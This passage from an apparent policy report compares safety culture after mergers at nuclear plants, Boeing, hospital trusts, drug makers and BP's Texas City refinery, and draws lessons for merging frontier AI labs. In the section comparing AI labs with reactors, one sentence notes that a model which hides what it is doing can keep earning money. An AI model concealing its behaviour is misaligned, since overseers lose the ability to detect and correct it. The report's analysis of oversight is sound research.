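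But consolidation explains only a small part of the rise in output. Each additional reactor under the same operator was associated with a gain of about 0.48 percentage points. The average reactor's operator ran fewer than three other reactors before the sales and more than six by 2009, so consolidation accounts for roughly 1.5 points. The association could be due to chance, although it was larger and clearer among reactors that utilities kept.

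The money at stake probably mattered more. A typical plant with two reactors earned about $120,000 for every hour it ran, almost all of it profit. The World Nuclear Association's *Power Plant Purchases, Mergers and Management Rationalisation* records that Entergy bought the Pilgrim plant from Boston Edison in 1999 for $14 million, plus $67 million for fuel. At the average electricity prices of the following decade, Pilgrim could take in $14 million in about 15 days at full power. Entergy therefore had a strong reason to prevent faults that could stop the reactor.

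Consolidation may have strengthened this incentive in another way. edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* quotes a researcher warning that one serious accident would be disastrous for the whole industry. If an accident forced every American reactor to close, a company with one reactor would bear about 1% of the industry's loss, while a company with 17, the largest fleet in Davis and Wolfram's data, would bear about 17%. Gan's merged labs likewise slow down because they would bear a larger share of the loss from an accident.

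The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversaw both sold and unsold plants, so strict regulation alone can't explain why the sold plants did better. But Hausman argues that the financial incentive worked only because the NRC could shut down an unsafe plant. Its inspections had led to some of the long shutdowns of the 1990s, which made that threat credible. NRC staff must also approve a new owner before a plant's licence can be transferred, and according to an NRC notice, they assessed whether consolidation required changes to the commission's rules and organisation.

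Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, extended the analysis of output to reactors around the world and found that the effects of opening electricity markets to competition varied widely by country, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. Differences in regulation may be one reason.

The new owners may also have cut staff. At six sold plants for which Davis and Wolfram had figures, employment fell by 18%, compared with about 6.5% at 24 plants that utilities kept. Patients fared worse after dialysis chains used fewer staff, but the nuclear data show no similar harm. Six plants are too few to show that the cuts were safe, and the safety records don't measure whether the remaining workers found it harder to object.

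### How AI labs differ from reactors and drugs

| | Drug companies | US nuclear plants | Frontier AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell or operate | Regulators approve each drug after trials in humans | Each plant needs a licence, and regulators must approve a new owner | No general licence in the United States, though some laws impose duties |
| Failures that outsiders can count | Recalls, failed inspections, reported side effects | Emergency shutdowns, fires, enforcement actions | Few, and labs control much of what the public learns |
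| Cost of a failure to the owner | Lost sales and lawsuits | About $120,000 an hour while a typical two-reactor plant is shut | Often small, unless the failure interrupts service or drives customers away |

The most important difference between reactors and AI labs is how safety affects income. Davis and Wolfram point out that the effect of competition on safety depends on whether safety and output go together or conflict. They often go together at a working reactor, because a well-maintained plant runs for longer. They conflict when an AI lab is deciding whether to release a model, because every extra week of testing delays sales. Competition may well make a lab's service more reliable, since the lab loses money at once if its servers fail, but a model that hides what it is doing can keep earning money.

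Even the nuclear studies can't rule out that the sales raised the risk of catastrophe, which Hausman calls the most important risk and says nobody can measure directly. If the sales had raised the chance of a meltdown tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year, there would still be a 68% chance that 48 reactors would run for eight years without one. Hausman uses smaller events as a guide, assuming that plants with fewer of them are also less likely to have a disaster. Researchers have even less basis for assuming this about AI, because they don't know which minor failures would precede a catastrophic one.

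Hausman also warns that the results may not hold for a plant about to close, whose owner might skip repairs because there are no future profits to protect. An AI lab that expects to run out of money unless its next model succeeds would have a similar reason to skip tests.

The closest nuclear equivalent to testing a model before release is the review that a reactor must pass before it can operate. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that American reactors with longer operating licence reviews went on to have fewer reportable safety events, after adjusting for many other differences. This doesn't prove that the extra time made them safer. But it is more relevant than the ownership studies to a merged lab's choice between three weeks and three months of testing, because the ownership studies began with reactors that had already passed their reviews.

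## Boeing after the 1997 merger: staff surveys and official inquiries

In 1997, the aircraft maker Boeing merged with its American rival McDonnell Douglas. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing has become the usual example of a merger that ruined a safety culture. On this account, finance-minded managers from McDonnell Douglas took over a company of engineers and stopped listening to them.

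The Boeing record covers what staff thought of a takeover and what happened to those who objected, which the hospital, dialysis and drug studies couldn't show. It contains strong evidence that Boeing's staff worked under pressure and that managers dismissed important warnings, but much weaker evidence that the merger caused this.

### What changed after the merger

Boeing was formally the buyer, but Harry Stonecipher, the chief executive of McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president and chief operating officer. *Why workers fell out of love with Boeing* (2011), an article in the union newspaper NW Labor Press, reports that most of the top executives and board members also seemed to come from McDonnell Douglas. It quotes a union spokesperson's joke that "McDonnell Douglas bought Boeing with Boeing's money". If this account is right, the deal was close to a reverse takeover, and McDonnell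 Douglas's habits spread to Boeing.

The new managers put profit first. *Rough Landings* (Greenberg, Grunberg and colleagues, 2010) recounts that Stonecipher aimed for double-digit profit margins and told staff in 1998 to stop behaving like a family and become more like a team, which drops members who don't perform. In 2004, he said he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Executives seldom state such an intention so plainly, but Stonecipher was talking about profit and never said that safety should come second.

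In 2001, Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle, near its main airliner factories, to Chicago. The best evidence that this affected safety work concerns human factors, the study of how people perceive and respond to the machines they operate. When Boeing developed the 757 and 767, around 1980, its human factors specialists worked in the Seattle area alongside pilots and engineers, and their flight decks set the standard for the industry. The specialists later lost influence through reorganisation, decentralisation, downsizing and the headquarters move, according to the *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, a 2024 report by a panel of outside experts to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator.

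This loss is relevant to the crashes because Boeing made faulty assumptions about how quickly 737 MAX pilots would react to a malfunction. But the panel didn't estimate how much each of the four changes mattered, and Boeing could have made all of them without a merger.

### Four surveys in ten years

Edward Greenberg, Leon Grunberg, Sarah Moore and Patricia Sikora, four academics, began studying Boeing's staff in 1996, a year before the merger. They mailed questionnaires to about 5,000 people, chosen at random from more than 80,000 who worked for Boeing around Seattle. They surveyed staff four times over ten years, interviewed about 60 people and ran 20 focus groups. Cascade PBS (2009) gives the number of employees in the study as 3,500, perhaps because not everyone replied.

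Job satisfaction and commitment to the company fell sharply, and stress rose. Greenberg and colleagues also describe a "culture of fear, distrust and silence" that emerged around the time of the merger. Employees had warned early on that Boeing was handing too much of its new 787 airliner to outside suppliers, but the researchers write that this culture silenced them. The 787 ended up about three years late. The evidence for this silence in *Rough Landings* is what employees told the researchers, and after the project went wrong, some may have remembered their warnings as clearer than they were.

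The decline in morale didn't last. *The Changing Workplace and Its Effects* (Grunberg, Moore and colleagues, 2008) followed 525 workers through all four surveys. Its title refers to the employer as "a Large Company", but the authors and dates suggest it was Boeing. By the last survey, most of the workers' attitudes to their jobs and the company had returned to their starting levels. Orders for the 787 had made jobs look safer, and engineers were glad to be designing a new aircraft again. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, five years after this recovery, so low morale in the years after the merger can't by itself explain how the company designed it.

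The recovery may look more complete than it was, because all 525 people studied had stayed for ten years. For example, ten workers might rate their commitment at 7 out of 10 before a merger and 4 after it. If six return to 7 and the other four leave without recovering, researchers who can follow only the six will report a full recovery.

People who left Boeing seem to have been better off. Moore told NW Labor Press that those who stayed had more depression and higher blood pressure, after adjusting for age and earlier health, but she said the cause was hard to show.

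KNKX (2015) reports that Grunberg and Moore, in interviews for a later book, found that people hired after the merger almost always rated the culture more highly than people hired before it. The newcomers may have judged it more fairly because they didn't miss the old company, or they may never have seen a more cautious way of working. Either way, staff turnover can raise a company's average score even if managers behave no differently. If veterans rate the culture at 4 and new hires rate it at 7, replacing half the veterans raises the average from 4 to 5.5. A merged AI lab's scores could recover in the same way when people who remember a three-month testing rule leave.

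The surveys have two other limits as evidence about the merger. Only one came before it, so they can't show whether morale was already falling. Boeing also changed in many other ways in the same decade. Grunberg blamed the loss of morale mainly on a "careless, cavalier attitude to layoffs", with Boeing hiring thousands of people and dismissing thousands a couple of years later.

### Pressure on the regulator's representatives

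Since 2009, an FAA program called Organization Designation Authorization has allowed some Boeing employees to inspect aircraft and approve designs on the FAA's behalf. More than 1,000 people now do this work. They answer to the FAA for it, but Boeing pays them. AI labs have no exact equivalent, but a safety researcher who can delay a release is in a similar position if the head of product sets their salary.

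In November 2016, while Boeing was seeking approval for the 737 MAX, it surveyed these employees, and more than 520 took part. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure included them in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Of those who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, four-fifths of them more than once. They complained of heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their two roles.

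When members of Congress asked about the 39%, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, replied that 97% of surveyed employees understood how to report undue pressure. But 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to a letter from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure about the investigation. In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing formal letters of investigation about possible pressure on these employees (Claims Journal, 2020).

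The survey is good evidence of a problem in 2016, but it is of little use for judging the merger's effect. Boeing had no comparable figure from before 1997, and a company that had never merged might have found the same.

### Warnings about the 737 MAX

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report. They received about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen formal interviews. The report centres on MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air. In both crashes, faulty readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

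In December 2015, a Boeing engineer questioned the reliance on a single sensor, and in June 2016 others raised concerns about the effects of bad sensor data and repeated activation. The House committee concluded that Boeing had either addressed these concerns inadequately or dismissed them. None of the engineers had an independent veto, so managers who had promised airlines an aircraft that needed little new pilot training decided whether to act on the concerns.

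The committee also described warnings from Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle. In June 2018, he emailed the head of the 737 programme to say that exhausted staff were bypassing established procedures. He recommended stopping the production line until workers could safely finish 38 incomplete aircraft parked outside. It took him more than five weeks to get a meeting. According to Pierson, when he said the military would stop work in such a situation, the programme head answered that "the military is not a profit-making organization".

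Pierson retired early that August. After the first crash, he wrote to the chief executive, then to the company's lawyers, and in February 2019 to every member of the board. The board never replied, and the second crash came less than three weeks after that letter. He then contacted federal agencies and later testified before Congress. Boeing did suspend production in January 2020, but its reason was that it had about 400 undelivered aircraft in storage.

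He documented how little a well-placed manager could achieve by objecting internally, even after 189 people had died in the first crash. However, the committee found no evidence that the production problems he reported had contributed to either crash. He had also worked at Boeing for only ten years, so he could not compare it with the company before the merger.

The committee's staff spend only two pages of the report on the merger itself, relaying press coverage and the recollections of current and former employees, who described a slow shift from engineering to finance. The staff don't test these accounts against other explanations, though later in the same chapter they describe a strong alternative, competition from Airbus.

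In 2003, after a scandal over a rival's documents, Boeing hired the former senator Warren Rudman to review its ethics. His reviews covered competitors' information and the hiring of government officials, so they can't show whether engineers felt able to raise concerns about an aircraft.

### New reporting lines and their results

After the second crash, Boeing's board changed the reporting lines so that, from 2019, all engineers ultimately reported to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. This gives managers responsible for schedules and costs less control over engineers' careers, an aim similar to that of NASA's independent technical authority. Boeing also created a safety organisation whose head reported both to the chief engineer and to a new safety committee of the board.

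Congress ordered the expert panel to judge whether such changes were working. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys, and held over 250 interviews at six sites. It had made 27 findings by February 2024.

| Change at Boeing | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| An online portal for confidential reports, opened in 2019 | Staff doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, whose handling of the reports the panel couldn't verify |
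| A safety management system, which the FAA accepted for the airliner division in 2020 | Many employees couldn't explain its purpose or procedures, and some doubted it would last |
| Separate management for employees who act for the FAA, from 2021 | Retaliation became harder but was still possible through pay and decisions about who would be furloughed |
| Safety targets in executives' bonuses | Product safety made up about 4% of the annual award for 2022 |

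Some of the engineers who acted for the FAA had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, "despite the 'on paper' change in reporting". Boeing's written procedures also described the old structure. Across the company, the manager who decided an employee's pay and promotion could also investigate that employee's safety report. When the panel asked Boeing how it measured the effects of its changes on employees acting for the FAA, the company supplied no figures.

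The interviews may have made the culture look better or worse than it was. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which could have made them guarded. On the other hand, two panel members came from unions that represent Boeing staff and had their own disputes with the company. The finding about the old procedures is more reliable than the findings about fear, because the panel could check it against documents.

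The panel had almost finished its work when a factory error caused another accident. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. CBS News reports that eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that workers had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without its four bolts.

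According to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, none of the specialists who were supposed to open and close door plugs was working when staff closed the one that later blew out. Nobody had filled in the required paperwork, so no quality inspector checked the work. Pierson had raised a similar concern in 2018, when he wrote that staff were bypassing established procedures. The case also shows a limit of protecting dissenters, since inspectors can't object to work that nobody recorded.

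In June 2025, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had made many safety improvements but had more to do (OPB, 2025). The NTSB urged the FAA to assess Boeing's safety culture (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The FAA had already accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations and was tracking each one, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

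Boeing employees acting for the FAA still came under pressure after the company separated their management. At a 2024 hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee, a senator said that the new structure had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that interference continued. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, a Boeing employee pressed a colleague who acted for the FAA to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the colleague had correctly judged that it didn't meet the required standards. These reports can't establish whether such pressure has become less common since Boeing's own survey measured it in 2016.

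### The case for blaming the merger

Those who blame the merger can point to its timing, the executives who came with it and what staff said. Morale was lower in the surveys after the merger than in the one before it. Stonecipher said he had set out to change the culture, and one employee told Grunberg that the McDonnell Douglas executives were "mainly finance guys" who cut through Boeing's people "like a knife through butter". The journalist Peter Robison also dates the decline from the merger, and *Lessons of Boeing's Cultural Decline* (Haupt, 2022) reports his view that conflict with employees began almost immediately.

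The testimony comes from many kinds of staff, including managers, engineers and mechanics, so it is hard to dismiss as one group's complaint. It is better evidence of what it was like to work at the company than of why an aircraft crashed. People may have blamed the merger for changes that would have happened anyway, because it was memorable and brought in recognisable newcomers.

Boeing also had money that it chose not to spend on a new design. The economist William Lazonick, whom the House committee cites, calculated that it paid out $17.4 billion in dividends and $43.1 billion in share buybacks between 2013 and 2019. The total is about six times the $10 billion an industry analyst thought an entirely new airliner would cost. Lazonick argues that the payouts may have left too little for testing and safety analysis. The payouts fit the priorities Stonecipher announced, although he had left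 Boeing in 2005.

### The case against

More than 21 years passed between the merger and the first crash. A culture can outlast the people who created it, but a longer gap leaves more time for other causes to contribute.

The most important of these was Airbus, Boeing's European rival. In December 2010, it announced a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner division told staff that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737 and expected to build a new small aircraft instead. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Boeing would have received this warning even if it had not merged. By August 2011, it had committed to the 737 MAX, which would cost about $3 billion to develop.

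Competition from Airbus explains Boeing's hurry better than it explains why managers dismissed objections to the software, since a company in a hurry can still fit a second sensor. But the episode is relevant to whether consolidation reduces racing. The merger had removed a competitor, although a weak one, and the two remaining large airliner makers still raced as soon as a big customer threatened to switch. This can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms.

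Outsourcing is harder to classify. If Boeing outsourced so much of the 787 because its new managers wanted quick returns, outsourcing was one way the merger did harm, but if Boeing would have done it anyway to cut costs, it is a separate cause. Boeing later reversed part of the policy. In December 2025, it bought back Spirit AeroSystems, a maker of 737 fuselages that it had sold 20 years earlier, in the hope of improving quality. In this case Boeing used consolidation as a remedy, though it is too early to judge the result.

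The FAA might have caught Boeing's mistakes, but it made mistakes of its own. After the first crash, it estimated that the 737 MAX could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't correct the software, yet it let the aircraft keep flying. An internal FAA review then found that Boeing had complied with the rules. Hausman argued that American nuclear plants stayed safe under new owners partly because their regulator could close them. The FAA had similar power over the 737 MAX but didn't ground it until after the second crash, so Boeing's culture did much more harm than it might have under a stricter regulator.

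Some of the pressures on Boeing's engineers also predated the merger. Greenberg and colleagues write that the industry knew Boeing as an engineers' company "until the late 1980s", about a decade before the deal. Airline deregulation had made customers more concerned about cost, and from 1993 Boeing sent managers and staff to Japan to learn Toyota's leaner production methods. *Rough Landings* concedes that Boeing had become somewhat bloated and needed to change. Greenberg and colleagues also present Boeing as typical of American companies that turned towards short-term shareholder value. If so, the same change happened at many companies that had no part in this merger.

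Boeing's head of personnel, Laurette Koellner, also gave a favourable early account in FlightGlobal, calling the merging of the two cultures "a success story". She credited the chief executive's decision to mix the two leadership teams immediately, and a training centre that cost $30 million a year and brought together managers from different divisions. But she was partly responsible for the work she praised, and staff surveys from the same period showed falling morale. Her optimism is useful mainly as a warning about relying on people involved in a merger to assess it. The students in Weber and Camerer's experiment also underestimated the trouble their mergers would cause, even though their careers did not depend on the outcome.

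### Why one company can't settle it

To measure the merger's effect, researchers would need to know how Boeing would have developed without it. The dialysis and hospital studies made the equivalent estimate from similar organisations that hadn't changed hands. Airbus is the only other company of comparable size that makes large airliners, but it is a poor comparison because it had different owners and a different regulator, and the merger also changed its market.

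The crashes themselves are only weak evidence that the merger made dangerous design flaws more common, because the same flaw caused both. Suppose a company like Boeing puts a flaw this dangerous into service once every 40 years on average. The chance of at least one such flaw in the 21 years after the merger would be about 41% if the merger changed nothing, and 65% if it doubled the rate. Someone who had considered these two possibilities equally likely should therefore raise the probability of a doubled rate from 50% to only about 61%. Even if such flaws were much rarer, that figure would not exceed 67%.

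Detailed evidence about how Boeing made decisions can support a stronger conclusion than a count of crashes. For example, an email in which a manager rejected a second sensor to meet a target set by Stonecipher would directly link the merger to the accident. The House committee obtained hundreds of thousands of pages, but its report describes no such document. The records connect the dismissed warnings to schedules, costs and the promise of minimal pilot training, all of which had more immediate causes in the events of 2011 than in the 1997 merger.

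With wider coverage, the staff surveys could have come closest to an answer. They sampled only the Seattle area, so they can't show whether McDonnell Douglas's former staff lost or gained confidence, or whether morale fell just as far at aerospace companies that didn't merge. In an extract from their 2016 book *Emerging from Turbulence*, Grunberg and Moore acknowledge that it is similarly hard to show that disengaged staff harm a company's results, because so many other factors affect those results. To learn more from the next merger of AI labs, researchers would need to survey both labs several times before the deal, keep following the people who leave, and ask the same questions at a lab that stays independent.

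## Inquiries into merged hospitals, drug factories and a refinery

At Boeing, the first crash came two decades after the merger. At the hospitals, drug makers and oil refinery in this section, the trouble came within a few years of the deal, and in most cases investigators or researchers questioned the staff. Staff testimony can show how a deal changes what happens on a ward or in a control room, which studies of death rates can't. It is weaker evidence about whether the same thing would have happened without the deal.

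### Familiar work in an unfamiliar hospital

Susan Haas, an obstetrician in Boston, once sent a doctor from her group to cover shifts at another hospital. Her malpractice insurer's guideline limited each doctor to three patients in active labour at a time, and she had firm assurances that the other hospital would follow it. After the second day on call, the doctor reported delivering 11 babies alone in 24 hours. A backup doctor's name was on the wall, but the staff didn't call that doctor. Haas tells the story in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Susan Haas, MD, MSc* (2019), and concludes that the only way to learn how another hospital works is to go there and watch.

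The same insurer paid for research into such risks because some senior surgeons worried about taking on hospitals whose methods they didn't know. Haas and her colleagues at Ariadne Labs, a health research centre, held more than 70 interviews. *The risks to patient safety from health system expansions* (Haas, Gawande and Reynolds, 2018) describes how growth can endanger patients. A small hospital may suddenly receive more patients than it can handle, or patients with needs it has never dealt with. Its drugs, equipment and test reports may change because the new partner wants everyone to buy the same things. Doctors may travel to hospitals where they don't know whom to call, and Haas found this to be the most common of these problems.

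Haas worries less about a new electronic record system, because a change that big comes with training and support. She may underestimate the risk, since Wang and colleagues named new record systems as a typical cause of a temporary fall in quality. But her reasoning explains why small changes, which nobody trains for, can be dangerous. The people in charge may not notice the danger. LaPointe, in *Healthcare Mergers, Consolidation Increase Patient Safety Risks*, quotes Haas and her co-authors as writing that the teams who carry out these deals typically have little expertise in patient safety.

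Nobody knows how much harm results. Haas told the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, that the project started from anecdotes and that ordinary quality measures don't capture the effects of such deals. The large hospital studies may therefore have missed some harm, but the unmeasured risk could also be small. Her main remedy, for which the evidence is also anecdotal, is a list of questions for doctors from both hospitals to discuss before a deal, such as how each hospital chooses its department heads.

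An AI safety researcher who moves to a buyer's lab is in much the same position as the visiting doctor. They know how to test a model, but not which manager can delay a release or whether anyone ever calls the designated backup.

### London's missing managers

In England, public bodies called NHS trusts run hospitals, mental health care and community services. For *All Pain and No Gain?* (2003), Protopsaltis, Fulop and colleagues studied all nine trust mergers that took effect in London in 1998 and 1999. Two years after the mergers, they interviewed 96 people at four of the merged trusts, from chief executives to outside watchdogs.

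These mergers did harm mainly by taking up managers' attention. The new trusts were slow to appoint middle managers, and in every trust senior managers lost control of strategy and daily operations at some point early on. Some outlying community services went for months without enough managers. Plans to improve services fell at least 18 months behind, and Fulop told the trade magazine HSJ (2002) that some delays had reached two and a half years by the third year. HSJ (2002) also reported that England's health inspectorate had already warned that mergers were distracting managers from clinical quality.

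Some members of the official patient watchdogs believed that services had neglected clinical standards, citing periods when complaints rose. Senior managers gave a more positive account than the people running the services or outside observers did. The interviews can't show how many patients, if any, were harmed.

The trusts' finance managers also believed that cutting the number of management boards had saved £500,000 to £750,000. Protopsaltis and colleagues put the average saving at £179,000 in the first year and £347,000 in the second, and found no evidence that any of this money had gone into patient care.

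One merged hospital trust tried to extend the use of written treatment protocols from one partner, where doctors and nurses already worked from them, to the other, which had a traditional hierarchy led by its doctors. A board member said the two were four miles apart but "two decades in terms of culture and practice". The attempt failed, which supports the suspicion that a careful partner's habits spread slowly.

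But the mergers gave small specialist services, such as forensic psychiatry and child mental health, more influence and bargaining power by combining units that had been scattered across several organisations. Service managers at one community trust also felt that the merger had freed them from a stifling, old-fashioned culture. This is some of the best evidence that consolidation can help a minority to be heard. Two labs' small safety teams might likewise have more influence after a merger, provided that the merged lab kept them together.

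Protopsaltis and colleagues blame the delays directly on the mergers, and the people they interviewed saw the delays firsthand. But they did no comparable interviews at trusts that hadn't merged, and new government policies were also putting pressure on services at the time. The mental health trust suffered least, largely because managers in each borough already controlled its services and kept running them through the merger.

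### Birmingham and the fear of speaking up

In April 2018, University Hospitals Birmingham, which ran the large Queen Elizabeth Hospital, took over the neighbouring Heart of England trust. Heart of England had a deficit of £90 million and a history of safety scandals, according to ITV News' *10 damning findings uncovered in the University Hospitals Birmingham report* (2023). The enlarged trust employs more than 22,000 people.

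The best-known warning came in 2017, before the merger, when the consultant Emmanouil Nikolousis reviewed the deaths of haematology patients at the Queen Elizabeth. The BBC's *Climate of fear putting patients at risk, say doctors* puts the number of deaths at 20, while NHS Birmingham and Solihull, the body that oversees local health services, puts it at 12. Nikolousis criticised a lack of "ownership" of patients and believed that some of those who died could have lived. He left the trust in 2020, and the BBC made his concerns public in December 2022.

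NHS Birmingham and Solihull then announced three reviews. It commissioned the first from Mike Bewick, a former deputy medical director of NHS England. His team judged the trust a safe place to receive care but found consistent reports of bullying. The team recommended that an outside specialist re-examine the deaths Nikolousis had analysed, according to NHS Birmingham and Solihull's *Patient safety review University Hospitals Birmingham published*. The re-examination still hadn't begun in June 2023, six years after Nikolousis's review.

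The merger can't have caused deaths that happened before it at the buyer's own hospital. It may have made the warning easier to overlook, because Bewick's team also asked how well the haematology department had integrated since 2018 and who was accountable for it. But a trust that had never merged could also have neglected an unwelcome report.

The trust commissioned a separate review of its culture, thevaluecircle's *Independent organisational culture review* (2023). Of the staff surveyed, 62% knew how to raise a concern, but only 16% thought the trust would take it up. As at Boeing, staff could know the reporting procedure without trusting it. More than half said they had felt bullied or harassed at work. The survey drew 2,884 replies, about 13% of the workforce, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

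The evidence that the trust punished critics is mixed. Before the reviews, the BBC reported that the trust had referred more than 20 doctors to the medical regulator and that none of the referrals led to any action. Bewick's team examined 17 cases and found nothing exceptional about them. Some had ended in a criminal conviction or the loss of a medical licence. But Bewick's second report, iQ4U's *Oversight Report of Phase 1,2 and 3 Reviews* (2023), describes senior doctors who spent so long under investigation that they lost skills and needed retraining. One surgeon had been off work for more than five years without a resolution. The reasons for these suspensions varied, but a doctor who saw a colleague's career stall like this would have cause to keep quiet.

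Accounts of the reviews differ on how much to blame the merger. The law firm Wright Hassall says in *Patient safety in Birmingham compromised by toxic culture* that Bewick's team traced many of the problems to the merger. The culture review calls it a mistake to single out one cause. It lists the merger, repeated restructuring and the pandemic among the reasons staff still identified with their old organisations five years later. Among those surveyed, 65% felt respected by their own team and 27% by the trust as an employer.

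Trainee doctors' ratings of the trust are the most useful evidence on timing, and they fell clearly between 2018 and 2022. ITV News reports that the reviewers compared these ratings with those from other places that train doctors. The pandemic affected all of them, so it can't easily explain why Birmingham did worse. But the comparison starts in the year of the merger, so it doesn't show whether ratings were already falling. The trust also got a new chief executive in September 2018, according to The Independent, and Bewick's first report included complaints that his leadership was "overzealous". This makes it hard to separate the effects of the merger from those of the new leader.

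Dyer (2023), in *Birmingham trust is taking a defensive approach to patient safety matters*, reports that the national health ombudsman doubted the reviews' independence. NHS England's *Education quality review* (2025) later found significant progress in haematology training at one of the hospitals the trust had taken over.

### A factory that ignored its quality manager

Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham merged in 2000 to form GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which inherited a SmithKline Beecham factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico. Cheryl Eckard, a GSK quality manager, visited the factory and found tainted water, dirty conditions and different medicines mixed together, according to Hodgson Russ' *Whistleblower Lawsuit Costs GlaxoSmithKline $750 Million*. She said that she warned the company and that it fired her instead of fixing the problems, according to Fierce Pharma's *GSK to pay $750M over adulterated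 drugs*.

Eckard took her case to court. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seized all stocks of two drugs from Cidra. Her lawyers, Getnick & Getnick, call it the largest seizure in the agency's history in *Pharmaceuticals — Adulterated Drugs*. In 2010 a GSK subsidiary agreed to plead guilty, and the company agreed to pay $750 million in all, of which Eckard received $96 million. GSK said it had worked hard to correct the faults and had closed the plant in 2009 for business reasons, according to FDAnews' *GSK Makes $750 Million Settlement Over Manufacturing Investigation* (2010).

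The case is strong evidence that GSK disregarded a serious warning, but it offers almost no evidence about the merger. Prosecutors could prove that the drugs were adulterated without having to explain how the factory got that way. The drugs in the plea date from 2001 to 2005, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline Will Plead Guilty and Pay $750 Million to Resolve Manufacturing Deficiencies* (2010), so they allow no comparison with the years under SmithKline Beecham. Eckard's visit even illustrates how a merger can help safety, by bringing in people who aren't used to a site's bad habits. It didn't help at Cidra because the managers she told could overrule and then dismiss her.

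### A fraud that the buyer inherited

Dinesh Thakur, a director at the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, found that the company had falsified data about its drugs. He told senior managers before the company was taken over, but they didn't correct the problem. In 2005 he left and reported the fraud to the American authorities, and in 2007 he filed a lawsuit, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Ranbaxy pays US$500m to settle generic drug manufacturing fraud case*.

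In 2008, while the authorities were still investigating Ranbaxy, the Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo bought control of it. Daiichi Sankyo paid the chief executive and his brother $2 billion for their 34% share and acquired another 30% elsewhere, as Fortune's *The latest to claim fraud at generic Lipitor maker Ranbaxy* (2013) reports. In 2009 the FDA publicly accused Ranbaxy of falsifying data. In 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven criminal counts and agreed to pay $500 million, but prosecutors charged none of its executives, according to Fortune's *Dirty medicine* (2013). Keown (2016), in *Ranbaxy Laboratories Owners ‘Deliberately Buried’ Information From Daiichi Sankyo*, reports that a tribunal ordered the brothers to pay Daiichi Sankyo $525 million for hiding the fraud during the sale.

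The takeover didn't cause the fraud, which began years earlier, and the tribunal blamed the sellers. But the case shows how a warning can fail to reach a new owner. Thakur had left three years before the sale, and his complaint stayed under court seal until 2013. The seal protected him but also kept the details from potential buyers. The sellers knew more about the problem than anyone, but they also had the most to lose by disclosing it. A company buying an AI lab could reduce the same risk by interviewing former safety staff instead of relying on the managers who are selling.

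### Budget cuts at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers were restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City when a drum overfilled. Flammable liquid shot out of its stack, and the explosions and fires that followed killed 15 people and injured 180, according to a digest by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2025), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. BP had acquired the refinery in its 1999 merger with the American oil company Amoco.

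BP's own audits had repeatedly identified many of the problems that led to the accident, according to *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007). Internal documents from 2002 to 2005 described serious safety problems at Texas City and at 34 other BP units, according to *CSB Investigation of BP Texas City Refinery Disaster Continues* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Shortly before the explosion, consultants surveyed the refinery's staff and found that many hourly workers thought they could die there on any given day.

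Management responded by looking for more savings. BP's chief executive had ordered all the company's refineries to cut fixed spending by 25% after the merger, although much of Texas City's equipment was in disrepair. In late 2004, refinery executives set a "challenge" to cut budgets by another 25% the following year. EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* explains that budget cuts left the refinery with fewer operators, fewer trainers and a smaller training budget. Executives had made major cuts without assessing the effect on safety, according to Process Engineering's *Cost cutting BP bosses blamed for Texas City disaster* (2007).

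The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's refinery inquiry (2007) came closest of these inquiries to blaming a merger for a disaster. It found safety failings "at all levels of the BP Corporation" and traced some of them to cuts that followed the deal. But maintenance spending had been falling through the 1990s, when Amoco still ran the refinery, as the board's chair said in Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. If Amoco would have kept cutting at the same rate, the merger made little difference. BP rejected the argument that budget cuts were to blame, and a spokesman told EHS Today that the company's own investigation hadn't found budget decisions to be a root cause.

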